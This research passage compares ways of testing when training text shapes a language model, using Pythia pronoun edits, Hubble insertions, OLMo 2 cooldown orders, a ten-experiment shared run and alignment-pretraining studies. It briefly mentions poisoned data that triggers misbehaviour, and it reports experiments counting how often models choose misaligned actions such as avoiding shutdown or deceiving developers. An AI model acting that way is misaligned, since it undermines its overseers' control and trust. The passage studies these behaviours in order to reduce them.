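Biderman and colleagues argue that they needed the exact data order to isolate the effect of an edit, since order alone may change a model's measured bias. Two branches that share a new random order would also give a fair comparison. But with the original order, the researcher knows which texts the model has already seen, and can use the published model as an approximate control when there is no budget for a replay.

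Many released checkpoints contain only the parameters. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$), and each update is proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. When the gradients are mostly noise, positive and negative values largely cancel in $m$. With Pythia's setting of 0.9 for that average, the typical size of the ratio is

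$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9}{1+0.9}} \approx 0.23.$$

If Adam's averages start at zero, its bias correction makes the first ratio exactly 1 or −1. Every parameter then moves by the full learning rate, about four times as far as normal. The averages build up again within a few dozen steps, but in a branch of only 100 steps, the initial disturbance could be larger than the effect under study.

Losing the place in the schedule does more damage. At step 133,000 of a Pythia run, the learning rate is 11% of its peak, so a schedule that starts over would soon raise it ninefold. A data loader that loses its place starts again from the first batch, so the model repeats old text instead of seeing the text that was due next. If both branches have the same fault, their difference still measures the effect of the edit, but in a different run from the intended one. Pythia used no dropout (randomly switching off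 parts of the network during training), so there is one less source of randomness to restore.

A correctly restored run also resumes without a warmup, so a sudden large change in the text can disturb training. *Train Once, Answer All* reports a slight rise in validation loss when experimental text replaced 5% of the data in short continuations of this kind.

### Pythia with feminine pronouns

Biderman and colleagues used this method in their study of gender bias, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the run. They restored models trained on deduplicated data, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, along with their optimizer states. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also replaced the pronouns in the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

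Biderman and colleagues measured the effect on two benchmarks. Each question in one of them, WinoBias, describes two people by their occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and asks whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. They kept only the sentences that fit the stereotype, so a model that always follows stereotypes scores 1 and a model that guesses scores 0.5. Scores fell at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one.

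A score may fall toward 0.5 because, after 10,000 steps without masculine pronouns, the model is more likely to answer "her" whatever the occupation. Always answering "her" would score about 0.5 if the questions are evenly split. That can't explain the largest model's score below 0.5, so that model must have changed in some other way too.

On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. This evidence is weaker, because the benchmark's scores are erratic and there was only one retrained model for each condition. If the edit had done nothing, the preference would still have fallen at all four sizes 1 time in 16. The edit had little effect on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the models had not simply become worse at language.

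The experiment shows that text seen late in training can change a bias substantially, even when the updates are small. Under Pythia's schedule, the last 7% of steps account for about 1.3% of the run's total learning rate, and the last 21% for about 5%. The deduplicated models were also in their second pass by then, so they had already trained on all of this text with its original pronouns.

Editing the pronouns late in training doesn't show where the bias came from. The early text may have created the bias and the late edit covered it up, or the model may follow whatever pronouns it has seen recently, in which case the early text hardly matters. Comparing the runs that edited the last 7% and the last 21% of training can't distinguish these explanations, because the longer edit both started earlier and changed three times as much text. A better test would be to edit steps 113,000 to 123,000,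 return to the original text for the last 20,000 steps, and check whether the bias came back.

Earlier edits take more compute to test, because a branch that starts at step $g$ of a run with $T$ steps uses $(T-g)/T$ of the full run's compute, even if the edit itself is short. At Pythia's original efficiency, the five pronoun runs take about 4,600 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 51,000 for five complete runs. Editing the first 7% of training instead would have required the full 51,000.

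### Inserting the same texts at different times

To include exposures early in training, *Hubble* trained six 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, or 48,000 steps. It inserted the same collection of book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into a different part of each run. One model received the texts only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four each in a single quarter. It randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies.

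The model that saw the texts in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end of training. The model that saw them in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout the run. At intermediate checkpoints, scores on the texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions and declined after they stopped.

The four quarter-length windows give the cleanest comparison of position, because the texts, the number of copies and the average spacing are the same. The last-quarter model and the model trained on the texts throughout the run also differ in spacing. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps for the last-quarter model and every 188 for the other, so the extra memorization could come partly from the closer repetition.

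Even the four windows don't separate position from the learning rate, which followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak and averaged about 15% of the peak in the last quarter. The late texts were remembered better even though the updates were much smaller by then, which suggests that having less time to forget the texts mattered more than the size of the updates. The balance can differ under other schedules, as it did in the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

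*Hubble* also contains an example of interference. One of the inserted tests was ELLie, which asks about sentences with omitted words. A standard model scored near zero on it. The models trained with insertions correctly answered more than half of the questions that were never inserted, because many of these shared a first sentence with questions that were. The developers concluded that ELLie couldn't be used to study how repetition affects memorization.

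In a study of dispositions, this spillover is the effect being measured, so the control has to be another model trained without the inserted text.

### One cooldown in three orders

Reordering text without changing it can show how much order matters by itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the OLMo 2 release already includes such an experiment. At both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, there are three checkpoints from the cooldown that they describe as trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, roughly 1% of pretraining. (This conflicts with the different mixes of text that *From Copying to Composition* reports for the 7-billion-parameter runs, so researchers should check the configuration files before relying on those.)

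They used the checkpoints to test whether a passage came from a particular run. They generated 640 tokens with one model and checked whether that model assigned the text a higher probability than the other two did. The median p-value was 0.006 at 1 billion parameters and 0.001 at 7 billion. The effect of data order in the last 1% of training can therefore be detected in a few hundred words of output, though not reliably. With only two models for comparison, a quarter of the p-values at 1 billion parameters were above 0.14.

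In a more controlled version, they trained models with 3 million parameters on 500,000 children's stories, then repeated only the last 2% to 10% of training on reshuffled stories. Repeating 2% was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens.

The same checkpoints could be used to estimate the effect of timing on memory. Suppose text $i$ appears at step $p_{iA}$ in cooldown A and step $p_{iB}$ in cooldown B. A researcher who can recover both orders could fit

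$$L_A(i) - L_B(i) = \alpha + \beta\,(p_{iA} - p_{iB}) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $L$ is log-likelihood, $\alpha$ is any overall difference between the models and $\beta$ is the effect of seeing a text one step later. Each text serves as its own control, so its difficulty cancels. The coefficient still combines recency with the falling learning rate, since all three runs have the same schedule.

The three runs show how much a disposition's score varies when only the order of the cooldown data changes. The effect of any edit to the cooldown has to exceed this noise. Three scores give only a very rough estimate of it. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

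### Ten experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* cuts the cost of full retraining by putting ten experiments into the same run. The researchers retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments together changed 1.8% of the text. They covered topics such as contaminated benchmarks, invented facts, math problems and poisoned data that makes a model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears.

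Because the data order was known, the researchers could train the new model on the same batches as Ai2's model, apart from the experimental text. Both models also started from the same initial parameters, so the unedited control could start from Ai2's published checkpoint at step 90,000. The researchers only had to train it for another 10,000 steps so that both models ended with the same cooldown. The experimental run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 290 GPU-hours per experiment.

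The ten changes barely affected the model as a whole. Its validation loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control, and its accuracy on untouched benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%. The run also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies. In the contamination experiment, for example, benchmark questions inserted four times raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and questions inserted 144 times raised it by 19 points.

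Every 1,000 training steps in one experiment, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts and changed how often they would appear next. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. This is a practical way to find out how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact, but the timing is no longer random, because the model's progress determines when the text appears.

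Experiments can share a run only if they don't affect each other's results. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run contains the set of experiments $S$. The requirement is that

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

have the same distribution for every set $T$ of other experiments. Checking this directly would take a full run for each combination, so the researchers used short continuations. They trained an existing OLMo 2 checkpoint for 100 steps with the text of one experiment making up about 1% of the data, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and once with all of them together. To see how much the scores moved by themselves, they also followed the model over 2,000 ordinary steps.

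The method detected interactions where the researchers expected them. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science exam, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The method found no significant interactions among the experiments themselves, including at a much later checkpoint and in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

This is good evidence against large, immediate interactions, but the method could miss one that builds up over 100,000 steps. It also couldn't cover one of the ten experiments, which tested whether a model can complete texts that the researchers had kept out of its training data. The checkpoint had already trained on those texts, so leaving them out for 100 steps changes almost nothing.

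Experiments on dispositions are harder to combine in one run than experiments on facts or trigger phrases. The paper warns against sharing a run between experiments that target similar behaviors or that change a large part of the data. Text meant to make a model more agreeable could easily affect a test of honesty, so the two experiments should have separate runs unless a short continuation shows no connection between them.

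### Alignment-related text at different stages

Two 2026 papers vary when a model is trained on text about how AI systems should behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a second stage with a renewed learning rate, longer documents and higher-quality text.

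One of the four models was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI system in a high-stakes situation chose either a harmful or an acceptable action. These documents made up about 1% of both stages. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they picked the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the other 1,503.

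| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the documents about aligned AI is too large to be noise, and it carried over to the held-back scenarios. The 6-point rise from the documents about misaligned AI is much less certain. It appears only in scenarios with matching documents, and the reported error bars reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, not across training runs. The filtered model is also an imperfect test of the effect of AI discussion, because more than 9% of its pretraining text was replaced with repeats of other documents.

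The differences partly persisted through fine-tuning and preference training, which were identical for all the models. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

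They report that adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of the run, captured most of the benefit, so a developer could add them when midtraining an existing base model. But if the documents still made up 1% of the text, the late-only model was trained on about an eleventh as many of them as a model that had them throughout. It was also trained on them at a renewed learning rate and alongside multiple-choice questions in the format of the test. Comparing the two models therefore can't show whether the same number of documents would have worked as well earlier.

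*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety interventions begin, and the best starting point depends on how the model generates its answers. Under ordinary sampling from the most probable tokens, the safest base models were those whose interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, while a model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. With SafeBeam, a decoding method that steers a model toward safer completions, the earliest start worked best.

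The paper suggests that a model may benefit from training on general safe text before the interventions begin. The dose could also explain the results. If each intervention continued to the end of pretraining, a model that started it at 20% received twice as much as one that started at 60%. Both starting points gave good results, so a larger dose is probably not always better, but an intermediate dose could be best regardless of when the model receives it.

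The two papers seem to give different advice, since the first finds that the last tenth of training is enough and the second favors starting in the middle or at the very beginning. They don't directly conflict. One measures choices between two written actions and the other the safety of generated text, and Tice and colleagues don't claim that late exposure is the best option, only that it is efficient. Neither comparison separates timing from everything that changes with it, and the earlier experiments do only a little better:

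| Comparison | Same total dose | Position separated from learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns replaced in the last 7% or 21% | No | No |
| *Hubble*'s four quarters | Yes | No |
| OLMo 2 cooldown in different orders | Yes | No |
| Documents about AI throughout, or only in midtraining | Probably not | No |
| Safety interventions with different starting points | Probably not | No |

A better experiment would use two runs, with the same number of documents inserted early in one and late in the other. The two insertion windows would be equally long and fall while the learning rate is constant, and both runs would end with the same cooldown. Comparing each with a third run without the documents would show how much the insertion had changed the model. The late run could branch off from the third run, but the early run would require repeating almost all of the training.

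### Choosing by cost

The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model took 7,120 A100 GPU-hours to train, which gives a common scale for the options.

| Approach | Approximate GPU-hours | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 16,300 texts at 96 published checkpoints | 25 | How one exposure affects the model's predictions of the same text, and how the effect fades |
| Twelve continuations of 100 steps | 60 | Whether an edit has any immediate effect, and whether experiments interfere |
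| Replaying the last 7%, with and without an edit | 1,000 | Whether late text can change a disposition |
| One full run shared by ten experiments | 7,120, or about 710 each | Effects of small, unrelated changes, including early ones |
| Four full runs with the same text in different quarters | 28,500 | Whether the effects of early exposure last |

Observation is the right choice when each text or rare subject has its own exposure time and outcome. Retraining a model to measure the average forgetting curve of ordinary web text would waste money, since the published checkpoints already allow thousands of comparisons. When the outcome is a single score for the whole model, it is usually better to skip observation and run the short continuations. If an edit to 1% of the text has no measurable effect within 100 steps, the researcher can strengthen the edit or improve the test before paying for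 a longer replay.

Partial retraining is also a poor way to study something that happened near the start of the run, so researchers have to consider model size too. A complete run of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model takes 510 GPU-hours, about the same as retraining the 1.4-billion-parameter model over the last 7% of its run. Using the small model allows edits at any point in training, but it may never develop the disposition being studied. It is a reasonable place to start for gender bias, while replaying the late part of a larger model's run is more likely to produce a useful result for sycophancy.
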